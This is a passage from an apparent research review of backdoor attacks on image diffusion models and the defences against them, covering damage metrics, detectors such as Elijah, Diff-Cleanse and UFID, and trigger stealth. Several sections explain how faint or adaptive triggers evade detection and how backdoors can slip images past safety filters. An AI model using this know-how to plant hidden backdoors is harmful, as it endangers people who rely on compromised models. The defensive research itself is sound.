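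The benign CLIP score instead compares ordinary prompts with the pictures that the backdoored model draws for them. It is the average CLIP score over many prompts, again multiplied by 100. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 MS-COCO captions for this score, and 10,000 images for FID and LPIPS. The table gives their results for backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that turn dogs into cats. Textual inversion and DreamBooth are two versions of the Personalization attack.

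| Attack | FID | LPIPS | Benign CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 |
| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 |

DreamBooth is the most harmful attack by all three measures, as it was by the multimodal judge's accuracy scores. How textual inversion and EvilEdit compare depends on the measure. Their FIDs are 18.44 and 17.67, and their benign CLIP scores differ by only 0.04, but EvilEdit's LPIPS is 32 times as high.

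Textual inversion and EvilEdit affect ordinary output differently because they change different parts of the model. Textual inversion learns an embedding for the trigger and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a prompt without the trigger produces almost exactly the same picture as before. EvilEdit changes weights in the cross-attention layers, which every prompt passes through, so the pictures change even without the trigger. On average, though, they look as realistic as before and match their prompts equally well.

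LPIPS measures change, which need not be damage. If a dog now faced left instead of right, LPIPS would rise even if the new picture were just as good. A user could use LPIPS to discover that someone has altered a copy of a model, but only by comparing it with the original, and honest fine-tuning would also raise the score.

### Damage close to the target

FID, LPIPS and the benign CLIP score are usually averages over a broad sample of prompts, so they can miss damage that affects only a few. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for such damage in models whose text encoder carried a backdoor. They used the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with "black and white photo" as the hidden style, and tested it without the trigger on two groups of prompts:

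- 120 prompts related to the target, which combined 20 subjects, such as a cat or a bridge, with six descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo";
- 120 control prompts with neutral descriptions, such as "photo" or "image".

The clean and backdoored models drew each prompt from the same random seeds. Chen and Zhu then took two measurements. The semantic drift score shows how far the backdoor has moved a prompt x in the text encoder's embedding space:

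SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

This is one minus the clean similarity that Struppek and colleagues had averaged over ordinary captions. The other measurement is the change in how well the picture fits the prompt, according to a separate, clean copy of CLIP:

Δs(x) = s(x, backdoored model's picture) − s(x, clean model's picture)

A negative value means that the backdoored model's picture fits worse.

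The average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was a dog. The backdoored model also drew a cat in colour when the prompt was "a black and white photo of a cat". So the model could apply the style when the trigger was present but could fail to apply it when a user asked for it in plain words.

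On the black-and-white prompts, CLIP similarity fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of the clean model's usual score of 0.30, while the controls hardly changed. The difference was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). A count of the colour pictures would have been easier to interpret than a CLIP score.

An average over ordinary captions would hide this damage. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 captions ask for a black-and-white picture, and that the similarity falls by 0.10 on each of them. On the scale that Lin and colleagues used, the benign CLIP score would drop by

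5 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.05

This is about the size of the gap between textual inversion and EvilEdit, which looks negligible. When Lin and colleagues tested Rickrolling with the same black-and-white target, its FID of 19.05 and benign CLIP score of 26.45 did not reveal a problem. Clean accuracy can similarly hide damage to a single category.

Chen and Zhu traced the damage to two conflicting aims in the attacker's training, which are to move triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The target itself hardly moves, but the area around it shifts. As evidence, they found that small changes of wording altered the drift more near the target than elsewhere, and that the drift lay mostly along a few directions. They suggested that styles suffer more than objects because many different prompts share the direction that encodes a style.

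The evidence for object targets is much weaker. With a dog as the target, CLIP similarity did not differ significantly between dog prompts and controls (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures hardly support their claim of severe failures among the worst-affected prompts. At the worst 5%, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, and at the worst 1% the controls did slightly worse. With 120 prompts in each group, the worst 5% is only six prompts.

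The study also leaves some doubt about the cause. As a control, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captioned images and found little change, but they tested it on general prompts, not the black-and-white ones. Harmless fine-tuning might also damage the images generated from black-and-white prompts.

With textual inversion, by contrast, the changes in CLIP similarity centred on zero for both groups of prompts, apart from a few outliers, when black and white was the target. This agrees with the method's very low LPIPS in the tests by Lin and colleagues, and suggests that much of the damage comes from changing weights that ordinary prompts also use. Chen and Zhu argued that a defence that only disables the trigger would leave such damage in place, because the encoder would still process every other prompt with the altered weights.

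## Why classifier defences failed on generators and what replaced them, 2022–2026

Most defences against classifier backdoors depend on labels at some step, whether they search for a trigger, test a suspicious input or inspect the training data. A generator outputs images instead of labels, so that step cannot be applied. In 2023, An and colleagues presented Elijah as the first framework for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models, and found no earlier defence to compare it with. Researchers have since reused several ideas from classifier defences, but each time they had to replace the part that needed a label.

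Some defences check a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, while others check each noise sample or prompt for a trigger as it arrives.

### Trigger inversion without a list of targets

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier call any picture a bird usually means changing a large part of the picture, but in a classifier with a backdoor for "bird", a small patch is enough. The defender doesn't know the target label and therefore tries every label t in turn, looking for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

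average of loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ·size(m)

Here f is the classifier and x is a clean image. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. The loss is low when the classifier assigns the altered images to class t.

The defender then compares the mask sizes. Suppose ten labels need masks of size 20, 85, 90, 95, 98, 102, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, and divides each label's distance from the median by the result. The label with the smallest mask scores 80/14.8, or 5.4. A score above 2 counts as an outlier, so the defender would conclude that this label is the target of a backdoor.

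An and colleagues point out that the method needs a list of labels and clean images from the classes under attack, and that a diffusion model provides neither. Other classifier defences stamp a recovered trigger on clean images and report a backdoor if, say, more than 90% of them change label. That test fails for the same reason. Rawat and colleagues searched GANs for the target picture itself, but this only works if the defender knows what the picture looks like.

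Elijah searches for a trace of the trigger instead of a target. In the attacks on starting noise, the trigger shifts the mean of the noise, and the attacker trains the model to carry a related shift through every denoising step until the target appears. If μ_b and μ_c are the means with and without the trigger, An and colleagues model the shift at step t as a multiple of the trigger τ:

μ_b(t) − μ_c(t) = λ(t)·τ

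Checking this at every step would take too much computing, so they use only the first denoising step, T, where the distribution of the noise is known. The search minimises

Loss(τ) = ‖ E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖, with ε ~ N(0, I)

M is the network's estimate of the noise in its input, and E is the average over many random ε. For ordinary noise the estimates average about zero, so any average left after adding τ is a response to τ. The loss is low if that response is a weaker copy of τ. For the original type of diffusion model, the researchers set λ to 0.5, which gave the best detection when they tried values in steps of 0.1 on some of their models.

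A low loss is not enough to show that there is a backdoor. If τ is zero everywhere, both terms are close to zero in any model. The search therefore starts from random values, and the verdict depends on the pictures that the model generates when the recovered trigger is in the noise. Elijah generates 16 of them and calculates a uniformity score, the average distance between pairs:

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

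The score S is lower when the pictures are more alike, and it would be zero if the trigger always gave the same picture. If 12 of the 16 pictures showed the target and the other four were ordinary, 66 of the 120 pairs would match and S would fall to about 45% of its usual value, so the recovered trigger does not have to work every time. A second feature, total variation, measures how noisy the pictures are, because a clean model often produces poor, noisy images when given a strange shift.

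### Testing Elijah

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. In one test, they trained a random forest to separate clean models from models carrying a different attack from the one under test. Its accuracy was 100% for most groups and 98.4% for the two TrojDiff groups. In the other test, the defender had only clean models and set a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of them. Accuracy was then 92% to 100% with the uniformity score and 96% to 100% with total variation.

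Accuracy is a weak measure when most of the models in a test are of one kind. The Elijah evaluation used all 296 backdoored models but only about 30 clean ones, the fifth held back for testing. If these formed a single test set, a detector that labelled every model as backdoored would be right 91% of the time. Separate rates for missed backdoors and false alarms would be more informative. A plot of the two features is better evidence for Elijah than the accuracy figures, since it shows the clean and backdoored models mostly well separated.

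*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) later tested Elijah alongside its own method and reported less favourable results. It also checked whether each recovered trigger produced the attacker's target, using the same attack success rate (ASR) that attackers report.

| Attack | Elijah's accuracy, original test | Elijah's accuracy, retest | ASR of Elijah's triggers, retest | Diff-Cleanse's accuracy | ASR of Diff-Cleanse's triggers |
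|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, fixed image | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 100% | 62% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model | 100% | 100% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

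The two teams trained or collected their models separately, which may explain some of the gap. Jiang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method did better. They found that where Elijah failed, the two features it uses hardly differed between clean and backdoored models.

The success rates of the recovered triggers also raise doubts about some of the correct verdicts. Elijah classified every score-based model correctly, even though the triggers it recovered produced the target only 12% of the time. It must have detected some other difference between the clean and backdoored models, which might not exist in a model from another source. Jiang and colleagues add the practical objection that a defender who cannot produce the hidden picture has little evidence to support an accusation.

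### Searching for a loss of variety

Diff-Cleanse searches directly for an input shift that makes the generated images resemble one another, by maximising the average cosine similarity between their embeddings.

But clean models have such shifts too. Jiang and colleagues found patterns, which they called natural triggers, that made clean models generate near-identical pictures, usually a plain colour or noise. Neural Cleanse has a similar problem, because for any label there is some patch that will produce it, and solves it by comparing patch sizes across labels. Diff-Cleanse instead measures the repeated picture's entropy, or how varied its pixel values are, and adds a penalty if it falls below 0.1 or rises above 8.5. A blank picture usually falls below the lower limit, and random noise lies above the upper one.

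Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 65% to 100% for BadDiffusion, from 51% to 97% for VillanDiffusion and from 75% to 100% for TrojDiff. The penalty relies on the attacker wanting a picture that people would recognise, so a plain black target could escape the search.

Diff-Cleanse flags a model if at least half of the pictures the model generates have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with each other. The tests covered 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, so calling every model backdoored would have been right only 53% of the time. High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the detector works here than in the tests of Elijah.

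Comparing embeddings instead of pixels also extends the method to some targets that are not a single fixed image. Two pictures of horses in different poses barely lower Elijah's uniformity score, but an image encoder may give them similar embeddings. Jiang and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on TrojDiff models whose target was a class of images. The recovered triggers produced the right class 71% of the time when the class was in the training data and 73% when it was not.

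TERD, which Mo, Huang and colleagues published in 2024, also reconstructs a trigger and uses it to check both models and individual noise inputs. Like Elijah and Diff-Cleanse, it needs access to the model's weights.

### Disturbing the input

STRIP, a 2019 defence by Gao, Xu and colleagues, examines one input at a time. It blends a suspicious picture with many unrelated ones and runs the classifier on each blend. A cat blended with a car or a house confuses the classifier, so its predictions become uncertain and vary from blend to blend. If the picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the classifier keeps giving the target label with confidence. STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions:

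H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log pₙₖ

where pₙₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label k for blend n. With ten labels, H is 0 when the classifier is completely certain and about 2.3 when it considers all ten equally likely. An unusually low H suggests a trigger.

A generator has no label probabilities from which to calculate H. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, kept the idea of disturbing the input but measured whether the pictures stayed similar. Their method works in four steps:

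1. Make several altered copies of the input. For starting noise, add a little more random noise. For a prompt, append unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. Generate a picture from the original input and from each copy.
3. Turn the pictures into embeddings and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair.
4. Combine the similarities into one score, and reject the input if the score is above a threshold.

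UFID needs only the inputs and generated images from the model, so it works on a model behind a web service. The defender also needs a small set of examples to choose the threshold. Four altered copies of each input were enough for stable results, but the model must generate several images for each request.

Guan and colleagues argue that even a small change in the noise alters an ordinary picture a great deal, while triggered noise still produces the target. How far the first claim holds may depend on the sampler. DDPM, the original sampler, adds fresh randomness at each step, so two pictures can differ even if they start from the same noise. DDIM can run without that randomness, so a tiny change in the noise might leave an ordinary picture almost unchanged, and ordinary inputs would then look more like triggered ones.

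They scored UFID with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The first four rows of the table come from models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and the others come from Stable Diffusion with face and Pokémon data.

| Attack | Target | AUC, first dataset | AUC, second dataset |
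|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Class outside the training data | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TrojDiff | Class inside the training data | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling | Hidden prompt | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Rickrolling | Added attribute | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Personalization | Object | 0.82 | 0.81 |

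In both halves of the table, the AUC falls as the target allows more varied images. A backdoor with a fixed target image produces that image whatever phrase the defender appends. If the backdoor only swaps one object or adds an attribute, the rest of the picture still follows the prompt and changes with the phrase, as it would in a clean model. The attacks differ in other ways, so the table is not a controlled test of target types. But Guan and colleagues give the same explanation, and warn that UFID performs worse on attacks such as BadT2I, whose triggered pictures are as varied as ordinary ones.

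TERD had a perfect AUC on all the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff tests. Unlike UFID, it has access to the model's weights, but it doesn't apply to text-to-image models.

### What detection scores mean in use

A working filter needs a threshold, and AUC does not measure performance at any particular one. Guan and colleagues therefore also reported recall, the share of triggered inputs that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall was 95% and precision 93% for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, compared with 72% and 76% for Personalization on faces.

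Recall describes the filter itself, but precision also depends on how common triggers are in the test. If half of the test inputs had triggers, the Personalization figures imply a false-alarm rate of

0.72 × (1 − 0.76) / 0.76 = 23%

Triggers would be rare on a real service. If one prompt in 1,000 had one, the filter would catch 72% of triggers but wrongly reject about 227 ordinary prompts per 1,000, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. For BadDiffusion, the false-alarm rate would be about 7%, and 1.3% of alarms would be correct. A filter with an AUC close to 1 can therefore still reject enough ordinary prompts to annoy many users. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

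The scoring also affects how to interpret a test in which the attacker knows about the defence. Guan and colleagues trained TrojDiff models to respond to the trigger with a mixture of the target image and ordinary pictures, so that the outputs would look more varied. UFID detected fewer triggers as the share of ordinary pictures rose. Guan and colleagues still considered the attack a failure, because the average MSE from the target jumped above 0.15, and a picture at that distance looks nothing like the target.

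But the MSE of 0.15 was an average over a mixture of outputs. If ordinary pictures had an MSE of 0.3, half of the outputs could have matched the target exactly, and an attacker who can repeat a request would need only a few attempts to get one. A thresholded ASR, as in *VillanDiffusion*, would show what share of outputs matched the target.

### Sorting the training data by class

Two defences from 2018 use a classifier's internal activations to look for poisoned examples in its training data. A poisoned "bird" class contains pictures of real birds and pictures of other things with the trigger added. The trained network labels the real birds by their features and the other pictures by the trigger, so the two groups often produce different activations.

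Activation clustering, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, collects the activations in the last hidden layer for all the training images with one label and divides them into two clusters. In a clean class, the division is usually arbitrary and fairly even. A small, distinct cluster may consist of poisoned images. Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Mądry, uses the direction v in which the features of a class vary most. Each image gets the score

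score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)²

where R(x) is the image's feature vector and R̄ is the class average. Poisoned images tend to lie far from the average along this direction, so the defender removes those with the highest scores and retrains the classifier.

Both methods compare images that share a label. An ordinary diffusion model's training images have no labels, and in text-to-image data almost every image has its own caption. If the defender analysed all the images together, the direction of greatest variation would probably separate harmless groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes.

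Even defenders with a good way to group the images often lack the training data. Guan and colleagues note that people who download a model or use it through a web service cannot inspect its training. Some attacks also use few or no poisoned examples. For backdoors that turned dogs into cats, Lin and colleagues recorded 25,600 poisoned examples for Rickrolling and 500 for BadT2I, but six for each version of Personalization and none for EvilEdit. Six images are too few to form a reliable cluster, and searching the training data cannot reveal a backdoor made without poisoned examples.

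The diffusion-model defences in this section therefore do not sort training images into classes. Researchers still look for the trace a trigger leaves in the activations, but they now do so while the model generates a picture. Lin and colleagues compared how strongly neurons activated with and without the trigger. In a BadDiffusion model, a few neurons in the first layers responded much more strongly to triggered noise at the start of generation, and the difference then faded. In a Stable Diffusion model with a Personalization backdoor, the neurons differed less from one another, and the trigger's effect became clearer towards the end. This comparison requires the trigger, so it can help researchers study a known backdoor but cannot yet detect an unknown one.

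### Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, uses the fact that a backdoored classifier is easy to push towards its target label. The defender changes the weights in the way that most increases the classifier's error on a small set of clean, labelled images. A backdoored classifier tends to collapse under this change and assign the target label to everything. The defender then switches off the neurons most responsible. The method relies on labels both to calculate the error and to show the collapse.

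In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou and colleagues tried the first half of this procedure on BadDiffusion. They perturbed the weights and measured how close the resulting pictures came to the hidden target. The original method perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, but this made the gradients explode, so they had to change it. The results still depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. These are the MSEs for a model with a 5% poison rate, where a lower value means the search came closer to the target.

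| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

At the third pass, doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raised the MSE from 0.030 to 0.151. At 0.0001, the search came fairly close to the target, then collapsed to a black picture with an MSE of 0.106. Four of the other eight combinations of poison rate and learning rate also ended at exactly 0.106, which suggests they collapsed in the same way.

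These figures are better than a real defender could expect, because Chou and colleagues identified the third pass as the best by comparing each result with the true target. A defender without the target would see a series of different pictures and have no way to tell which to trust. In a classifier, by contrast, a collapse onto one label is easy to recognise.

Diff-Cleanse made pruning work by recovering a trigger first. Once Jiang and colleagues had a trigger, they could measure how much each channel, a group of weights that the network uses together, mattered for triggered and for ordinary noise. They estimated the importance of a channel from its weights θₖ and the training loss L:

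Importance = Σₖ | θₖ · ∂L/∂θₖ |

A channel's importance is approximately how much the loss would change if its weights were set to zero. The defender removes the channels whose importance differs most between the two kinds of noise, then trains the model briefly to repair its ordinary output.

Diff-Cleanse usually needed to remove only 1% to 2% of the channels. A general pruning method, which removes the channels that contribute least to ordinary pictures, had to remove 7% to 13%. Diff-Cleanse worsened the FID by 2.8 to 4.1 points, and the general method worsened it by 4.4 to 8.5. A rise of three points is not negligible, but in the BadDiffusion tests, changing the sampler moved the FID of one clean model by about as much.

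Jiang and colleagues reported that pruning could remove the backdoors completely. Their figures support this for BadDiffusion, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 1.00. For TrojDiff on CelebA with the faster sampler, it fell by 0.78, which would be complete removal only if the ASR was 0.78 before pruning. The TrojDiff average also includes targets that are classes in the training data, for which even a clean model has an ASR above zero.

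The trial by Chou and colleagues is consistent with the success of Diff-Cleanse. Chou and colleagues disturbed the weights to try to reveal an unknown target, whereas Diff-Cleanse used a recovered trigger to find the weights that responded to it. Pruning worked even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target, presumably because that trigger activated many of the same channels as the real one.

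### Checking that a backdoor is gone

Elijah removes a backdoor by retraining instead of pruning. It keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and trains the original to respond to triggered noise as the copy responds to ordinary noise. In a BadDiffusion model, this cut the attack success rate from about 100% to zero within five passes through the data. Ordinary training on a tenth of the clean data left it near 100%.

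Unlike a classifier, a generator can produce the clean training pictures itself. An and colleagues found that these synthetic pictures worked as well as real ones.

Testing only the attacker's trigger can miss a backdoor that survives removal. In an early version of the method, that trigger stopped producing the target after only 20 updates, but when An and colleagues ran the search again, they found another trigger that still produced it. The ASR measured with the original trigger would have been zero even though the backdoor remained. Adding ordinary training to the procedure solved the problem. The removal scores for Diff-Cleanse use only the attacker's trigger, so they would not reveal a second one.

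Chou and colleagues accidentally found another defence, which is to estimate the finished picture at each denoising step and clip its pixel values to the normal range. For a model with a grey box as the trigger, a hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%, clipping raised the MSE between the outputs and the hat from 0.00001 to 0.109 and left the FID almost unchanged. That MSE was still less than half the 0.241 of a clean model. Clipping requires no knowledge of the trigger or target and no training data, and it has no counterpart in a classifier. The researchers cautioned that a more advanced attack might get around it.

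The table sets out what became of the four families of classifier defence.

| Classifier defence | What it needs a label for | What goes wrong in a generator | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | Trying each possible target and comparing the results | No list of targets, and the real one is unknown | Search for a shift that persists (Elijah) or a loss of variety (Diff-Cleanse) |
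| Input perturbation (STRIP) | Seeing whether the prediction stays the same | No prediction, and pictures can match in part | Similarity between pictures (UFID) |
| Training-data statistics (activation clustering, spectral signatures) | Grouping images by class | No classes, and often no access to the data | No direct equivalent; activations during generation serve a similar purpose |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Measuring errors and recognising a collapse | Unstable search, with no way to recognise the target | Prune the channels that respond to a recovered trigger (Diff-Cleanse) |

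### Why the target still matters

Elijah, Diff-Cleanse and TERD all search for a pattern in the starting noise. When the trigger is a word or character in the prompt, the starting noise has the same distribution with or without the trigger. Elijah's loss therefore cannot detect a shift, however obvious the backdoor's effect on the picture. Partly for this reason, Jiang and colleagues restricted Diff-Cleanse to models without prompts. They suggested that defenders could counter text-based attacks by checking the text encoder or the distribution of the pictures.

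T2IShield, a 2024 defence for text-to-image models, uses cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears, and the map for "ball" where the ball appears. If a trigger replaces the whole picture, the other words no longer correspond to objects in it, and their maps look more alike. T2IShield treats this similarity as a sign of a backdoor.

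Guan and colleagues could not obtain T2IShield's code, so they quote results from its original paper. T2IShield had 80% precision and 95% recall on VillanDiffusion's fixed images, and 96% precision and 85% recall on Rickrolling's hidden prompts. Both targets replace everything the user asked for, so the attention maps should be most alike in these cases.

Lin and colleagues examined the maps for other targets and saw the effect clearly for a fixed image but not for an object replacement. With EvilEdit, the words of a triggered prompt kept separate maps, as expected if the backdoor changes only the dog and leaves the ball and the grass as the user described them. They reported example maps, not detection rates, so their evidence does not show how often T2IShield would miss such a backdoor.

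A different clue appeared in the EvilEdit maps, where the word "dog" pointed to a part of the picture that showed a cat. A detector could look for such mismatches, but it would need a classifier or another model that can name objects to recognise the animal. The defender would have to allow for that model's mistakes and for the errors that clean generators make with complicated prompts. Styles would need a different check, because a style affects the whole picture and may not correspond to any word in the user's prompt.

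More recent detectors rely less on whether the finished images look alike. NaviT2I (2025) looks for words in the prompt that cause unusually large changes in neuron activations early in generation. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses the normal course of denoising as its baseline. In principle, a defender can use such methods without guessing the target, whether it is a fixed image, an object or a style, as long as the trigger disturbs the process more than ordinary prompts do.

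## What it means for a generative backdoor to go unnoticed, 2022–2026

In work on classifiers, a stealthy backdoor usually has a trigger that people overlook and leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged. The triggered output hardly affects stealth, because a false "speed limit" label looks exactly like a true one. Rawat and colleagues' formal definition of stealth for generators also left out the triggered output and covered only the output on ordinary noise. But a triggered generator produces a picture, and the person who receives it may see that something is wrong.

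### Four observers

Whether a backdoor in an image generator goes unnoticed depends on who is looking, and at what.

| Observer | What they can examine | What could reveal the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the input (a person who writes a prompt or uploads a photo, or a program that draws noise) | The input | An odd word, character or pattern |
| Viewer of the picture | The output and usually the prompt | A picture that does not fit the request |
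| Buyer testing the model | Output on ordinary inputs | Poor quality, a leaked target, or drift on trigger-free prompts |
| Inspector of the internals | Weights, activations and attention maps | A trigger that a search can recover, or unusual activity |

One person may fill several of these roles. Lin and colleagues mention attackers who use a backdoor to get offensive images past a safety filter. Such an attacker both supplies the input and views the picture, so neither has to look innocent. If a user copies a prompt from a website without knowing that it contains a trigger, both the prompt and the picture have to look innocent to that user. If a company uses the generator to make training data for another product, perhaps nobody looks at the pictures, and even an absurd target could go unnoticed.

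### Targets that are easy to measure are often easy to notice

A fixed image such as the pink hat is the easiest target to measure but also the easiest to notice. A plausible object swap is harder to notice and to measure. A user who gets the wrong breed of dog will probably assume the model made a mistake, because clean generators also confuse breeds. To measure the swap, the evaluator needs a detector that can tell the two breeds apart.

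When a backdoor adds only a slight bias, no single picture is wrong. Suppose a model draws doctors as women in 50% of pictures without the trigger and in 40% with it. An evaluator who knew the trigger would need about 400 pictures with it and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A user who sees a handful of pictures has almost no chance of noticing it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on inserting bias, but none of the five target types in their benchmark covers this kind of backdoor. They also built a backdoor that draws three dogs when the prompt asks for one, and a user could easily mistake the extra dogs for a counting error. They show example pictures for that target but don't report a success rate.

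Sometimes the owner of a model wants a target that is easy to recognise. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, suggest using a backdoor as a watermark, so that an owner can show that someone has copied their model. Over 50 triggered queries, the average MSE between the output and the target image was 0.022 for the watermarked model and 0.452 for an unrelated one. They propose a threshold of 0.1 to separate the two. A fixed image suits this purpose because nobody could mistake it for an ordinary output.

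Backdoors that are easy to measure are usually also easy to notice, but there are exceptions. A viewer can easily notice a cat replaced with a zebra, yet there is no single correct picture to compare the output against. Conversely, a face generator could have one ordinary-looking face as its fixed target. A program could check for it pixel by pixel, but a viewer would become suspicious only after seeing the same face several times. Similarly, Rawat and colleagues imagined a generator that reveals records of real people in place of anonymised ones. Anyone with the original records could confirm the leak, but other viewers would see nothing unusual.

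### Triggers in the starting noise

The first noise triggers for diffusion models were recognisable shapes or pictures, such as a grey box or Hello Kitty. Li and colleagues argued that people could easily spot these, and replaced them with a faint pattern that the attack learns during training. Lin and colleagues call this attack InviBackdoor. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used faint patterns adapted from research on fooling classifiers. Li's and Han's teams each describe their triggers as the first invisible or imperceptible ones for diffusion models.

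Li and colleagues and Han and colleagues both measured visibility by how much the pixel values changed. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Li and colleagues limited the l∞ norm to 0.2 for starting noise, whose values have a standard deviation of 1. Han and colleagues compared clean images with copies that carried a trigger.

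| Dataset | Trigger | l∞ | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | UIBDiffusion | 0.04 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier attacks | 0.47 | 6.21 |
| CelebA-HQ | UIBDiffusion | 0.05 | 12.74 |
| CelebA-HQ | Earlier attacks | 0.80 | 19.84 |

On the CelebA-HQ faces, the new trigger's l∞ norm was 16 times smaller than the old one's, but its l2 norm was only about a third smaller. A faint pattern over the whole image can add up to nearly as much change as a bold object in one part of it. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people, since the same change may stand out against a clear sky and disappear in grass. Both teams showed example pictures, but neither reported a test with human viewers.

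Whether people can see a trigger may not be the right test for starting noise, because a program normally draws the noise and nobody looks at it. An outsider cannot add a trigger to noise that a service draws itself. If the service accepts noise from outside, a program can check the values and may easily detect a pattern that people overlook.

In one version of InviBackdoor, the triggered noise may look like any other noise to a person, but calculating its variance would expose it. Li and colleagues drew a new trigger for each input to avoid repeating the same pattern. Each trigger came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and was added to noise that also had variance 1. By this definition, the sum has a variance of 2. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values, so the measured variance of ordinary noise would rarely differ from 1 by more than 0.1.

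Whether people can see the trigger matters more when they supply a picture. Li and colleagues also attacked a model that fills in a masked part of a photo according to a text instruction. They limited the trigger to 0.04 and kept it out of the masked part, where every pixel should be zero, so any other value would reveal it. With the trigger, the outputs had an average MSE of 0.0069 from the target. Without it, the backdoored model's FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for a clean model, and both had the same LPIPS.

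Defences that inspect the model have been less successful against faint triggers. Han and colleagues tested Elijah on UIBDiffusion models at seven poison rates from 5% to 90%. Elijah detected none of the backdoored models, and its removal procedure left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. TERD detected none of the noise inputs with the UIBDiffusion trigger, although it had detected all those with a grey box or a stop sign.

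Li and colleagues also called Elijah a complete failure against InviBackdoor, because the trigger it recovered made the model produce only black images instead of the hat. But Elijah's test for a backdoor is based partly on how similar a model's images are, and all-black images are as similar as possible, so it might have flagged the model without finding the target. Li and colleagues reported the failed recovery but not whether Elijah flagged the model.

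### How faint a noise trigger can be

A trigger in random noise cannot be arbitrarily faint, because the model has to distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise. Suppose the trigger shifts standard normal noise by a vector with l2 norm d. The best possible test multiplies each noise value by the trigger's value at the same position, adds up the products and divides by d. The result is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for ordinary noise and d for triggered noise.

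Let s be the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, and r the share of ordinary inputs that do. If z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, then every model must satisfy

z(s) + z(1 − r) ≤ d

For the trigger to work 99% of the time and the target to appear in at most 0.1% of ordinary outputs, d must be at least 2.33 + 3.09, or about 5.4. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is a shift of about 0.1 per value. Larger images allow fainter triggers because the shift is spread over more values. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so a shift of about 0.012 per value is enough.

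Li and colleagues tested close to this limit. They tried l∞ bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with two targets, a hat and a cat. At 0.1, where d can be at most 5.5, the average MSE was the highest of the four bounds for both targets (0.0023 and 0.0028). Both values are still low, and the MSE did not fall steadily as the bound rose above 0.1.

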